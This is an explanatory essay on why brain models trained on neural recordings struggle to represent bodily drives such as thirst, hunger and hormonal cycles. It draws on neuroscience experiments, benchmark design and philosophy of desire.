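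Most of these signals cause behaviour that then changes them. For example, a meal raises glucose and lowers ghrelin. Cortisol also acts on the hypothalamus to reduce its own release, so a stress response can fade even if the animal does nothing.

A rise of 1–2% in the concentration of a person's blood is enough to cause thirst. *The organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis and subfornical organ* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2023) describes how the lamina terminalis detects this rise, partly through a sodium-sensitive channel in the support cells around its neurons, and passes the signal on to the insular and cingulate cortex. Cortical recordings therefore contain only the result of this detection.

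A model may need the recent history of a bodily signal as well as its present level. Orexin neurons in the hypothalamus, for example, track how blood glucose changes over time in behaving mice, according to work cited in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A model would need recent glucose levels to reproduce this response.

The few people born unable to make leptin show what the lack of one hormone can do. They overeat, rarely feel full, become severely obese and do not go through normal puberty, as *Long-Term Stabilization Effects of Leptin on Brain Functions in a Leptin-Deficient Patient* explains. *When Leptin Is Not There* describes three adults from one Turkish family who received leptin injections for the first time. They lost 47.5, 60 and 76.2 kg in 18 months. The man went through puberty, and the women began to have regular periods.

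Leptin also changes activity in regions that human scans cover. *The Use of Functional MRI to Study Appetite Control in the CNS* reports that leptin reduced the striatum's response to pictures of food in two leptin-deficient people. Before treatment, the response in the nucleus accumbens and a neighbouring area was stronger for foods they liked more, whether or not they had just eaten. After treatment, this held only when they had not eaten, so leptin seems to have restored the normal effect of a meal on the appeal of food. *The Effects of Leptin Replacement on Neural Plasticity* reports that in another patient, a 15-year-old girl, six months of treatment lowered responses in the amygdala and the dopamine areas of the midbrain and raised them in the orbitofrontal cortex. These samples are tiny, but each person served as their own comparison. A model trained on scans from before and after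 such treatment could learn what leptin does to the cortex, but it would need the leptin level as an input.

### How drinking stops before the blood recovers

An animal has to stop drinking before the water reaches its blood, and mice stop at about the right amount. If a mouse short of 1 ml drank 0.2 ml a minute until absorption began, which takes 15 minutes or more, it would swallow at least 3 ml, three times what it needed.

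Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, compared the activity of thirst neurons in the subfornical organ with blood samples. The neurons were highly active in mice that had gone a night without water. Their activity began to fall at the first lick, was clearly lower within a minute, and held steady whenever the mouse paused. The mouse stopped drinking when the activity reached its normal level. Blood concentration had not yet changed five minutes after the water returned. Dehydrated mice did not drink while the team silenced the neurons with light, and they started about two minutes after the light went off.

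One way to write the prediction is

$$\hat{n}(t) = d(t) - q(t)$$

where $d$ is the water the blood is short of at time $t$, $q$ is the water the animal has swallowed but not yet absorbed, and $\hat{n}$ is the remaining need. After the mouse in the example drinks 0.4 ml, $d$ is still 1 and $q$ is 0.4, so the need is 0.6. Once the gut has absorbed that water, $d$ is 0.6 and $q$ is 0, and the need is still 0.6. Absorption moves water from one term to the other without changing the result, so the animal can stop at 1 ml while its blood is still short.

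To estimate $q$, the brain needs signals about how much fluid the animal swallowed and how salty the fluid was. The mouth and throat signal the amount. When Zimmerman and colleagues gave thirsty mice strong salt water, activity in the thirst neurons fell just as it did with pure water, then climbed back after about a minute because something further down had detected the salt.

Zimmerman, Huey and colleagues (2019), in *A gut-to-brain signal of fluid osmolarity controls thirst satiation*, pumped fluids into the stomachs of mice and found that the gut detects how concentrated a fluid is. Water quieted the thirst neurons after about 105 seconds, and salty fluid excited them in proportion to its concentration. The response was complete before the blood had measurably changed. Cutting the vagus nerve below the diaphragm greatly weakened the response, though a gut hormone may also contribute.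 Dehydrated mice given water directly into the stomach did not drink when offered more, unless the team used light to keep their thirst neurons active.

The group also imaged individual neurons in the median preoptic nucleus through an implanted lens. Water in the stomach inhibited about a quarter of the excitatory, thirst-promoting neurons there, and most of the neurons that responded to signals from the gut were also active during thirst. Individual neurons thus combine information from the mouth, the gut and the blood.

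The prediction can be wrong. In the 2016 experiments, cold, dry metal in the mouth quieted the thirst neurons of mice, although it supplied no water. Each lick of cold water also reduced the neurons' activity more than a lick of warm water did, which may be why sucking ice relieves thirst in people. But the neurons became more active as soon as hungry mice began to eat, before the food could concentrate their blood, and this made the mice drink with their meals.

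The same forecast affects the kidneys. Cells in the hypothalamus release vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water (Yang, Wang and Oka, 2021, *Predicting changes in osmolality*). *Neural basis for regulation of vasopressin secretion by anticipated disturbances in osmolality* reports that excitatory neurons that send signals to these cells became less active as soon as a bowl of water appeared. In the median preoptic nucleus and a neighbouring area, their activity fell below half its baseline within the first minute of drinking. The sight of water alone does not seem to affect thirst, since the thirst neurons that Zimmerman and colleagues recorded did not respond until the mouse drank.

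### Drugs that imitate a gut hormone

After a meal, the gut releases GLP-1, a hormone that reduces appetite. The body breaks it down within minutes, but drugs that act on the same receptors last much longer. Liraglutide is injected daily and semaglutide weekly. Tirzepatide, another weekly injection, also acts on the receptor for a second gut hormone. These receptors are common in the hypothalamus and brainstem, so researchers can use the drugs to test what happens when a signal from the body changes while a person's memories and surroundings stay the same.

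Martin, Carmichael and colleagues (2025), in *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity*, randomly assigned 114 people without diabetes to tirzepatide, liraglutide or a placebo for six weeks. The participants ate as much lunch as they liked at the start, after three weeks and after six weeks. The tirzepatide group ate about 930 kilocalories at the first lunch. After three weeks they had cut their lunch by 525 kilocalories more than the placebo group had, and after six weeks they were eating 72% less than at the start.

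The questionnaires also changed a great deal:

| Measure | Score before tirzepatide | Change on tirzepatide, week 3 | Change on placebo, week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving at that moment | 2.9 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Cravings for particular foods | 2.4 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Perceived hunger | 7.1 | −3.6 | −0.4 |
| Deliberate restraint in eating | 9.3 | +1.6 | +0.3 |

Cravings fell for sweets, fatty foods, starches and fast food, but not for fruit and vegetables. The difference in deliberate restraint narrowly missed statistical significance, so participants may have been trying slightly harder to limit what they ate. Martin and colleagues argue that the drug works differently from ordinary dieting, which relies heavily on restraint.

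The trial did not test memory or knowledge, but participants could still rate their cravings for cookies, pizza and French fries, so they evidently knew what these foods were. The drug cut how much they ate at lunch by more than half, and it probably did not do this by making them forget about food. Nausea was common on tirzepatide, but the results were similar when the team excluded everyone who had felt sick or vomited. Several of the researchers work for Eli Lilly, which makes the drug.

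Brain scans taken while participants looked at photographs of food changed far less than their behaviour. Tirzepatide made no significant difference in any region for highly palatable foods as a whole, the main category. For foods high in both fat and sugar, responses after three weeks were lower than on placebo in the orbitofrontal cortex, the hippocampus and two other areas, but these results were not corrected for multiple comparisons, and the difference had disappeared by week six. *Examining the Omission of Dietary Quality Data* summarises an earlier trial of liraglutide in 20 people with diabetes that found a similar pattern, with lower responses in the insula and putamen after 10 days but not after 12 weeks.

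Repeated viewing of the same photographs may have weakened everyone's responses, and fMRI can miss real changes. Even so, a model trained to predict such scans would learn very little about the drug. It would predict almost the same cortical response to a picture of cake before and during treatment, even though the person ate less than half as much at lunch while on the drug.

The effect may extend beyond food. Martin and colleagues cite studies of medical records in which people taking semaglutide used less alcohol, tobacco and cannabis. These studies can't establish that the drug caused the lower use, because people who choose to take it may differ from those who don't.

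### Running a model without the inputs

A model trained without bodily signals may still infer a drive such as thirst from the recorded neurons. Its estimate will then change the way thirst usually changed in the training recordings.

When mice drink ordinary water during recordings, licking and falling thirst always go together, so a model can predict the neural activity well by assuming that licking reduces thirst. If a researcher then simulates a mouse licking strong salt water, the model will predict that thirst keeps falling, but in a real mouse thirst returns within a minute or so. To predict this correctly, the model would need an input from the gut, or at least training sessions in which the mice drank different fluids.

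The simplest of the three main options for running such a model is to hold the bodily signals constant. This is reasonable for predicting the response to a short film clip, but it fails for behaviour meant to satisfy a need. The mice whose thirst neurons were kept active with light went on drinking with water already in their stomachs. A model fixed in the thirsty state would do the same, and one fixed in the sated state would never seek water.

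Another option is to record bodily signals alongside brain activity and feed them into the model. Sensors worn on the arm already estimate glucose every few minutes, but measuring most hormones still requires blood samples. A model trained on these data could learn how glucose affects the cortex. However, the recorded signals no longer fit when the model's behaviour differs from that of the person recorded. Suppose the person ate at noon and their glucose rose at half past twelve. If the model does not eat at noon, its glucose input still rises, because the values were recorded from someone who did.

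The remaining option is to simulate a body whose state depends on what the model does. The simulation can be simple. Diabetes researchers have built simulators of glucose and insulin, and in 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted one of them in place of animal trials for testing automated insulin pumps. Connecting a simulator to a cortical model is harder, because the model has none of the neurons that detect glucose, so the researcher has to decide which of its variables the signal should change. The brain emulation survey by Zanichelli and colleagues includes hormones among the inputs that an embodied emulation has to encode.

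### What simulated bodies contain

Researchers have already built detailed virtual animals, mostly to study movement. Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026), in *The embodied brain*, review several:

- The virtual rodent is a realistic rat body whose controller, an artificial neural network, learned to imitate the recorded movements of real rats. Activity in the network predicted activity in the real animals' striatum and motor cortex.
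- Two fly bodies, NeuroMechFly and FlyBody, can walk over rough ground or fly through a virtual landscape, using simulated vision and, in NeuroMechFly, smell.
- BAAIWorm joins a neural network based on the wiring of *C. elegans* to a body with realistically placed muscles. It moves toward an attractive target in zigzags, as real worms do.

The review discusses joints, muscles, touch, vision and smell, but describes no model with hormones or a metabolism. Some simulations estimate the energy an animal spends on a movement, but that is different from simulating a body that runs low on energy and needs food.

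Newer projects have the same focus. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) puts a model of the spinal cord's walking circuits into a simulated rat. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the fly's wiring diagram as the structure of a movement controller. *Mus siliconus* (2026) proposes a digital mouse that combines neural dynamics, muscles and touch.

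*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 172,433 neurons from a single fly, with no training, inside the simulated body NeuroMechFly. The simulated fly found its way around walls to 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas. When the same leg commands were replayed with the senses switched off, it reached only 2%, so the behaviour depended on feedback from the body's movements.

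Sugar on the simulated fly's taste neurons activated the motor neuron that helps extend its feeding tube, as in real flies. Water did not activate it, although a thirsty fly extends the tube for water and an earlier simulation of the fly's brain also responded to it. Neither simulation has a variable for thirst, so neither can change its response to water according to thirst. Adding muscles would not fix this, because the missing input is the state of the fly's blood.

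Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a similar simulated fly that walks toward food, stops to groom itself and then eats. Its brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The company acknowledges that internal state, learning and hormonal changes are "largely missing". It also notes that hunger, fullness and mating state change how a real fly responds to the same stimulus. The simulated fly eats because it touches simulated sugar, and nothing in the description suggests that eating would make it lose interest in food.

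Lifelike movement is also weak evidence that a simulated brain is accurate. *The digital sphinx* asked whether a worm's brain could control a fly's body. After reinforcement learning, the combined model imitated fly behaviour convincingly. One of the paper's reviewers read it as a reply to Eon's publicity, which had referred to "brain uploading". If a worm's brain can be trained to make a fly's body walk, walking does not show that a simulated fly brain is accurate. A drive would be a harder test, because the model would have to change its behaviour as its needs changed.

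*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes robots that regulate their energy by imitating animal metabolism, and learning systems whose reward depends on how close their internal variables are to target values. These systems have something like needs, but their controllers are not models of a recorded brain. None of the projects described here combines a body that has a metabolism with a model fitted to neural recordings.

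### Whether motivation needs a body

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has long argued that feelings are the brain's representation of the body's condition, and that things have value for an animal because they help or harm the regulation that keeps it alive. In the 1990s he and his colleagues proposed that bodily reactions such as sweating guide decisions by marking options as good or bad. They tested this with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players choose cards from decks, some of which offer large wins but lose money over time. Healthy players began to sweat before choosing from the bad decks and learned to avoid them, while patients with damage to the lower frontal cortex did neither. In 2019 Kingson Man and Damasio extended the argument to machines, proposing robots with soft, vulnerable bodies so that events could help or harm them.

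People whose bodies no longer produce these reactions provide a direct test of the proposal. In pure autonomic failure, a disease that begins in middle age, the nerves that control heart rate, blood pressure and sweating stop working. *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004) found that such patients did as well as healthy people on the Iowa Gambling Task, recognising emotional faces and several tests of social understanding. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions, and the researchers thought that result needed confirmation. So people can make normal decisions about rewards without a racing heart or sweating palms.

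The researchers suggest that the patients' brains may use "as if" representations in place of the missing bodily reactions. Damasio's own theory allows for this, so the result damages the theory less than it first appears to. The patients had also lived with working nerves for decades and might have developed differently without them.

Evidence from spinal injury is less consistent. In 1966 the psychologist George Hohmann, who was himself paralysed, reported that patients with injuries high in the spine felt anger and fear less intensely than before their injury. Later studies that compared patients with uninjured people mostly found no such decline. *Patients with Chronic Spinal Cord Injury Exhibit Reduced Autonomic Modulation* found altered control of the heart during an emotion-recognition test, but did not measure how much the patients wanted things.

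In both conditions, the brain still receives signals from the body through the vagus nerve, which bypasses the spinal cord, and through the blood, which carries salt, glucose, leptin and ghrelin to the hypothalamus. The patients therefore show that motivation survives the loss of some bodily feedback, but they can't show that hunger or thirst would survive the loss of all of it.

Others argue that a brain needs the body's signals but not the body itself. Activating a sated mouse's thirst neurons makes it drink, whatever the state of its blood. Leptin reduced the Turkish patients' hunger even though it was injected rather than made by their own fat. On this argument, a model that received the right values at the right times would lack nothing that a brain has.

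This argument is convincing for wanting in the functional sense. A simulated water supply that falls over time and rises when the model drinks could provide the closed loop that wanting requires. But the signals would have to be accurate, and there are many of them, probably including some that researchers haven't identified. A defender of Damasio's view could also reply that nothing is really at stake for the model, because a researcher can reset a simulated body at any time. That objection matters more for whether the model would feel thirst than for whether it would seek water.

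The "as if" explanation may also apply to recording-trained models, because the people and animals in their training data have lived with ordinary bodies. A model without a body could plausibly reproduce emotional reactions that its source learned over a lifetime, such as unease at a risky bet, but it could not reproduce the source's response to water loss that has not yet happened.

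## Short recordings and slow drives

A mouse becomes very thirsty only after many hours without water, but most recording sessions last less than two hours. So a recording may not show how a drive develops, even if the probe is in the right place and the data include signals from the body. Other influences on what an animal wants, such as its reproductive cycle, change even more slowly.

### From milliseconds to years

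The table below compares these processes with an 80-minute session. That is the average session length in BrainWideBench, the benchmark that Andre and colleagues built from the International Brain Laboratory map.

| Process | Timescale | What one 80-minute session captures |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | About a millisecond each | About 45 million spikes |
| Arousal, as tracked by noradrenaline fibres | Cycles of 2.5 to 33 seconds | Roughly 150 to 1,900 cycles |
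| Thirst and hunger | Hours to build up, much less to satisfy | Usually one fall |
| Day and night | 24 hours | 6% of a cycle |
| Mouse reproductive cycle | 4 to 5 days | 1.1% to 1.4% of a cycle |
| Human menstrual cycle | About 28 days | 0.2% of a cycle |
| Puberty | Weeks in mice, years in people | Effectively one moment |
| Ageing | A year or two in mice, decades in people | Effectively one moment |

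Recording several sessions per animal helps only a little. The benchmark's pretraining set holds 561.5 hours of recordings from 126 mice, or about 4.5 hours per mouse over three or four sessions. That is 4.6% of a four-day reproductive cycle and 3.7% of a five-day one.

Sessions on different days could still record a female at different stages of her estrous cycle, and 45 of the map's 139 mice were female. Angelaki and colleagues report the animals' sex, age and weight but not the females' cycle stage, so a modeller can't group the sessions by stage. Laboratories can usually determine the stage from a vaginal swab in a few minutes, so future datasets could include it with little extra work.

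Some of the 12 laboratories recorded during the animals' light phase and others during the dark phase, when mice are normally most active. Differences between day and night recordings could therefore come from other differences between the laboratories.

The mice were between 13 and 178 weeks old. All were past puberty, so the data contain nothing about how puberty changes an animal's drives. Researchers can study ageing by comparing young mice with old ones, but the recordings don't follow any individual as it ages.

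### What a one-second window shows

The benchmark's models normally receive these recordings in one-second windows, with about two million windows for pretraining. According to the paper's main text, models forecast the last 200 milliseconds of each window, but the appendix describes a target of five 20-millisecond steps, or 100 milliseconds.

Forecasts this short depend heavily on a neuron's recent activity. A simple formula using only each neuron's own recent spikes reduced the error by 11% compared with always predicting the neuron's average rate, and the best model reduced it by 18%.

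The benchmark also tests whether models can decode eight things from neural activity: licking, whisker movement, wheel speed, the speed of each front paw, the contrast of the picture on the screen, the mouse's choice, and whether it got a reward. None of these is a drive. Licking comes closest, but the test covers only the second after the mouse learns whether it was right, when licking mostly reflects whether water is available.

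Suppose a neuron fires 10 spikes per second in a thirsty mouse and 6 in a sated one, and the change takes a whole session. Within a single window, its rate falls by less than 0.001 spikes per second, far too little to detect. The *level* of thirst is easier to recover. A few neurons can be enough, as in Allen's mice, so a model could learn to distinguish windows recorded when a mouse is thirsty from those recorded when it is sated.

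The model can't learn from isolated windows how an animal gets from one state to the other. Simulating an 80-minute session by feeding each forecast back into the model would take 24,000 steps of 200 milliseconds, and thirst should fall by about 0.004% of its full range in each. An error of that size at every step could cancel the fall or make it twice as fast, but it would barely change the score for a single forecast.

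Longer context windows would help with drives that change during a session. Decoding models in the benchmark can already use up to 20 seconds of context, but that is less than 0.5% of an average session.

### How a slow drive becomes a constant

Some drives hardly change during a whole session, let alone a window. A simple model of one neuron shows what happens to them during training:

$$\ln \lambda_i(t) = b_i + c_i D_s + f_i(t)$$

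Here $\lambda_i(t)$ is the expected spike count of neuron $i$ in time step $t$, and $b_i$ is its baseline. $D_s$ is the level of the drive in session $s$, $c_i$ is how strongly the drive affects this neuron, and $f_i(t)$ covers everything that changes from moment to moment.

If $D_s$ is constant, the data determine only the sum $b_i + c_i D_s$. For example, a neuron with baseline $b_i = 0.2$ and drive effect $c_i = 0.5$, at drive level $D_s = 0.8$, has a sum of 0.6 and fires about 1.8 spikes per step when $f_i$ is zero. A neuron with a baseline of 0.6 and no response to the drive would fire at the same rate.

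Recording the same neuron at another drive level would separate the two explanations. But the International Brain Laboratory teams reinserted their probes for each session, so a model treats each session's neurons as new and cannot link a neuron's activity across two stages of the reproductive cycle.

The models can also store the constant in parameters that belong to a single session. They need such parameters because recordings differ in how many neurons they contain and which ones. NDT-Stitch, for example, uses a separate layer for each session to convert its neurons' activity into a common format, and another layer to convert it back. About 33 million of the model's 43 million parameters lie outside the shared network, almost all in these layers. That is roughly 500 for every recorded neuron. For a new mouse, the researchers keep the shared network and train new layers from scratch.

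These parameters can capture anything that stays constant during a session, including hormones and age as well as the laboratory, probe position and recording quality. This helps in decoding wheel speed in a new mouse, because the shared network doesn't have to account for those differences.

The absorption may not be complete. If receptive females had a distinctive pattern of activity across many neurons, the shared network might learn it, because the same pattern would recur in different mice. Researchers could check by trying to read a female's cycle stage from the model's internal variables, but they would need to know the stage already.

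### Why thirst is hard to separate from fatigue and drift

Thirst does change during a session. The mice in the International Brain Laboratory map earned 3 microlitres of water for each correct answer. The average session had 645 trials with about 81% correct, which comes to 1.6 millilitres of water, or nearly 7% of the body weight of a typical mouse in the study. Angelaki and colleagues found that towards the end of sessions, the mice made more mistakes and took longer to start turning the wheel.

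Falling thirst is an obvious explanation, but the mice had also been working for over an hour with their heads fixed in place and may have been tired or bored. The brain also moves slightly relative to the probe during a session, so the electrodes gradually pick up different signals from the same cells.

All these changes run in one direction. Let $u$ be the fraction of the session that has passed, and suppose thirst falls steadily as $1 - u$. A neuron whose rate is $6 + 4(1 - u)$ because of thirst has the same rate as one that follows $10 - 4u$ because of drift. Adding more sessions doesn't help tell the two apart if thirst falls the same way in each.

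The sessions ranged from 401 to 1,525 trials, so at the average success rate a mouse drank between 1 and 3.7 millilitres of water. Modellers could use this variation without a new experiment. The data include every reward, and a running total of the water drunk would be a rough measure of thirst. This total would separate thirst from the passage of time better than from fatigue, because a mouse that has earned more water has usually also done more work.

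Some of the quality checks make sense for studying decisions but remove evidence about thirst, because they tend to exclude data from mice that no longer want water. To be included in the data release, a session needed at least 250 trials and 90% correct answers on the easiest pictures. Andre and colleagues also dropped trials in which the mouse took more than 10 seconds to respond, because it may not have been engaged. Angelaki and colleagues analysed only responses that began within two seconds.

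Sessions received a warning if the rhythm of licking changed substantially over time, since the change could be real behaviour or a fault in the video tracking, and the two are hard to tell apart. Sessions with a warning could stay in the pretraining data, but the 29 sessions used for evaluation had to have none. The benchmark is therefore less likely to test models on mice whose licking changed as they filled up.

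### Training on early data and testing on late data

The benchmark's decoding tests use the first 40% of a session's trials for training, the next 20% for tuning, and the last 40% for testing. Andre and colleagues tried the same split for predicting neural activity. They took a pretrained NDT-Stitch model, trained it further on each of ten sessions, and compared its accuracy on the middle 20% of trials with its accuracy on the last 40%. Accuracy dropped sharply in nearly all the sessions, both for forecasting and for reconstructing hidden neurons.

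The team attributes the drop to non-stationarity, meaning that the recording's statistics change over time. Because of probe drift and spike-sorting errors, a unit may no longer correspond to the same cell later in the session, and the model's parameters for that unit then stop working. This explanation is plausible because drift is a well-known problem with these probes.

A change in the mouse could also produce the drop. The model is trained mostly on data from when the mouse is thirsty and alert, then tested on data from when it has drunk much more and is performing worse. The comparison can't show how much each cause contributes, and the benchmark paper includes no test of satiety as an alternative explanation.

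To solve this, the team cut sessions into five-minute blocks and spread the training, tuning and test blocks throughout. Accuracy on the tuning and test blocks was then about the same. Because every test block is next to a training block, the model is rarely tested on a level of thirst that wasn't in the training data from a few minutes earlier or later. This makes comparisons between models more reliable, but it also hides the failure that matters most for predicting how the animal behaves once its needs have changed.

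Separating thirst from the other causes requires sessions in which they do not all move together:

- Researchers could let the mouse drink before some sessions. Thirst would start low, while fatigue and drift would develop much as usual.
- They could make a full mouse thirsty again late in the session, by injecting salt water or by activating its thirst neurons with light, as Allen and colleagues did. Thirst would rise while the probe went on drifting.
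- They could estimate drift separately, from how the size and position of each neuron's spikes shift across neighbouring recording sites.

Angelaki and colleagues suggest a related experiment for a different purpose. They would compare the same licking movements before and after the mouse has drunk enough, to help distinguish the brain's response to reward from its response to licking.

### Spreading recordings over weeks

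Zanichelli and colleagues note that every recording method trades duration against coverage, precision, signal quality and the harm it does. But tracking a slow drive doesn't always take more hours of recording. The 4.5 hours per mouse in BrainWideBench could instead be recorded in eighteen 15-minute sessions on consecutive days, which would span about four reproductive cycles with four or five samples of each.

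This schedule works best if the researchers can record the same neurons every day. A second-generation Neuropixels probe, introduced in 2021, is small enough to leave in a mouse's brain, and its developers followed individual neurons for more than two months, long enough for at least 12 reproductive cycles. Only four of the 699 insertions in the International Brain Laboratory map used a second-generation probe, and the laboratories recorded at most four sessions through each opening in the skull.

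Implanted probes can reach the hypothalamus if aimed there, but their recordings also contain other slow changes. Tissue reacts to the implant, and cortical neurons can change what they respond to over weeks even when the animal's task stays the same. A model would have to separate these changes from the hormonal cycle, although the cycle's regularity should help.

Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024) followed a drive system across the estrous cycle in *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*. They attached miniature microscopes to the heads of female mice and filmed neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus that control whether a female accepts a male. The mice moved freely and interacted with males for 5 to 10 minutes at a time. The team recorded an average of 89 neurons per mouse.

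The females' own actions explained only about 8% of the variation in a typical neuron's activity. To find what the neurons shared, the team fitted a model with a few hidden variables. One of them rose slowly during mating and peaked just before the male ejaculated. It had a time constant of about 111 seconds, so without further input it would take nearly two minutes to fall to 37% of its starting value. Over one second, the length of BrainWideBench's usual windows, it would fall by less than 1% and look flat.

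The female was more receptive when this variable was higher. The team describes the underlying pattern as a line attractor, a row of states in which the activity can stay until an input moves it along. When they briefly suppressed neurons in the area with light, the activity left the line and then returned to it.

Repeated imaging showed that the attractor disappeared during the parts of the cycle when the females were unreceptive and returned later, and that it depended on hormones. A model trained on a single day's recording would have captured the attractor or missed it, depending on the day. The recordings were short, but they revealed the change because they were spaced across the cycle. They covered only one small group of cells, so they did not show how the rest of the brain changed at the same time.

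### Implants that record from patients for years

Human recordings can last much longer than mouse ones. Some people with epilepsy have a device in the skull that monitors the places where their seizures begin and delivers a pulse when it detects unusual activity. In 2018, researchers reported on 37 patients with these devices, some with recordings spanning ten years. Abnormal activity between seizures followed a daily rhythm and a longer one, most often of 20 to 30 days. Men had these longer rhythms too, so the menstrual cycle cannot be the whole explanation.

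This is good evidence that the human brain has slow rhythms that an ordinary recording session would miss. But the device mostly saves event counts and short clips, and its electrodes are usually in the cortex or hippocampus. A model trained on the data could learn to predict the rhythm without learning what produces it. Implants that let paralysed people control a computer can also record for years, but typically from areas of the cortex that control movement.

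A few implants record closer to the drive system. In a pilot study published in 2022, two people with binge eating disorder had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, which receives dopamine from the midbrain. Slow electrical waves there became stronger during food cravings, and the device used them to trigger stimulation. Recordings like these could show how craving varies over months of ordinary life. They don't include the hypothalamic cells that sense the need for food, and two patients are too few to train a general model.

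### Scanning people across hormonal cycles

Scanning doesn't require surgery, so researchers can scan the same person many times. Most of these studies measure connectivity between brain regions. In *Functional brain network topology across the menstrual cycle is estradiol dependent*, Liparoti, Troisi Lopez and colleagues (2021) used magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields that neurons produce. The arrangement of the brain's networks varied with estradiol, the main form of oestrogen, and correlated with how well the women felt.

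*Idiosyncrasy and generalizability of contraceptive- and hormone-related functional connectomes* (2025) combined fMRI with hormone measurements from two datasets that followed people closely over time. Hormonal contraceptives were associated with widespread differences in connectivity, and natural changes in estradiol and progesterone with fewer. Contraceptive use is easy to record, and a model trained on scans without this information would have to treat its effects as part of each person's individual brain.

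These studies measure drive systems only indirectly. The fMRI signal from the hypothalamus is poor, and the main results concern large networks. The participants' hormones act on the hypothalamus as well as the cortex, so a change in cortical connectivity might reflect a change in drive. It might also be unrelated to what the person wants, and the scans alone can't show which is true.

*Dynamic community detection reveals transient reorganization of functional brain networks* followed one 23-year-old woman through a complete menstrual cycle. Her connectivity was largely stable, except mainly around ovulation, when networks briefly reorganised. Most of this change was within the default mode network, a set of regions active at rest. The study covered only one ovulation, so anything else that happened to her that week could have contributed. A model would need scans from several of her cycles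 to separate hormonal effects from those of other events.

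## Predicting a motivated brain and being a motivated agent

A model could predict the activity of a thirsty mouse's brain almost perfectly without being thirsty itself, just as a weather model can forecast rain without making anything wet. The philosopher John Searle, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), argued that running a program is never enough by itself to produce intentionality, the property of being about something, as a desire for water is about water. He thought intentionality comes from what brains physically do. Southern Illinois University Edwardsville's *Searle*, a summary of the argument, includes the slogan "Simulation is not duplication" and the weather comparison.

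David Reichert, in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument*, accepts that a simulation need not have every property of the thing it simulates. But he denies that this refutes functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a system, whatever the system is made of. A simulated storm isn't wet, because wetness requires water, but a simulated calculator really does add. Reichert is writing about consciousness, but the same question applies to thirst, which could require a particular material, as wetness does, or only the right functional role, as addition does.

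If thirst is like addition, a predictor could become part of a thirsty system. Researchers would use its predicted motor activity to move a simulated body, and feed the body's water level back into the model. If the body then drank according to need, the whole system would want water in the functional sense, though the predictor alone would not.

This reply depends on the predictor being good enough, which is harder to achieve in a loop than on recorded data. Each prediction on recorded data starts from something a real animal did, whereas in a loop the model's own mistakes determine its next input. If the model had a 1% chance at each step of reaching a state unlike any in its training data, it would have a 63% chance of reaching one within 100 steps.

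### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues use Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 distinction between simulation and emulation. Given the same inputs and starting conditions, both match a system's outputs, but an emulation does so because it implements the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A simulation need not reproduce those causes.

Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. It could copy the author's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would recall the event or report having no memory of it. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the author's brain.

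Neural recordings contain much more information than a diary, and they come from inside the brain. A model trained on cortical recordings might therefore approximate some of the causes within the cortex. But it would represent the influence of the hypothalamus as a pattern in the data, much as the diary model represents the author's childhood. It could come close to emulating the cortex while only simulating the drives that act on it.

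Zanichelli and colleagues also set minimum requirements for a brain emulation, including a complete and accurate wiring diagram, coverage of roughly the whole body, and several neuromodulator systems that interact and give each other feedback. Current recording-trained models don't meet these requirements. A model that did could still be inaccurate, since they concern what it contains and not how well it predicts. A simulation and an emulation may behave identically in familiar conditions, so the useful tests use conditions that the training data did not cover.

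### What counts as wanting

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, and their theories have different implications for a model in a loop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Desire* (2009) surveys most of the positions below.

| What it is to want water | Who holds the view |
|---|---|
| To be disposed to do whatever you believe will get you water | Michael Smith, Robert Stalnaker |
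| To have a mental state whose function is to make you get water | Ruth Millikan, David Papineau |
| To have a bodily urge that regulates the body through your choices | Mohan Matthen |
| To learn from getting water as a reward | Fred Dretske, Timothy Schroeder |
| To be disposed to feel pleasure at having water, or at imagining it | Galen Strawson, Declan Smithies |

Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that the "primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". A disposition to act is not enough for wanting, because it would imply that people who stutter want to stutter. Smith's version adds that the person acts on beliefs about what will work. A model that produces licking whenever a recorded mouse would have licked may be closer to stuttering than to wanting. Researchers could check by moving the water or putting it behind a lever, since a model that wanted water in Smith's sense would look for another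 way to get it.

Millikan and Papineau define a desire by its function. Training shaped the model's internal variables because they helped predict spikes, so on this account the function of a variable that tracks thirst might be prediction, even if the variable happened to move a simulated body toward water. The case that the model has a desire would be stronger if further training rewarded it for keeping the body hydrated.

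*Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* (Matthen, 2023) argues that hunger is a desire that doesn't derive from any more general one. A cold animal shivers automatically, but no automatic process can put food in its mouth. The body therefore has to regulate its energy by making the animal want to eat, which leaves the animal free to put off the meal. Matthen applies much the same reasoning to thirst. A model in a loop could come close to having such a desire if it had a simulated bodily need and could weigh that need against other goals.

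Schroeder, by contrast, attributes a standing desire for energy balance to the hypothalamus and treats hunger as a passing desire derived from it. If he is right, the underlying desire belongs to a part of the brain that most recordings leave out. Patrick Butlin argues that hunger isn't a desire, because it works indirectly, by changing what the animal finds rewarding. Matthen replies that a hungry visitor who finds delicious food on an obscure street will be more likely to go back there when hungry, so satisfying hunger rewards the behaviour as satisfying a desire would.

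Both Dretske and Schroeder link desire to reward learning. This is a problem for most models trained on neural recordings, because their weights stay fixed after training and they would learn nothing from getting water. On Schroeder's theory, though, a creature that could neither move nor feel would have desires if it learned in the right way, so simulating a body would matter less than letting the model learn.

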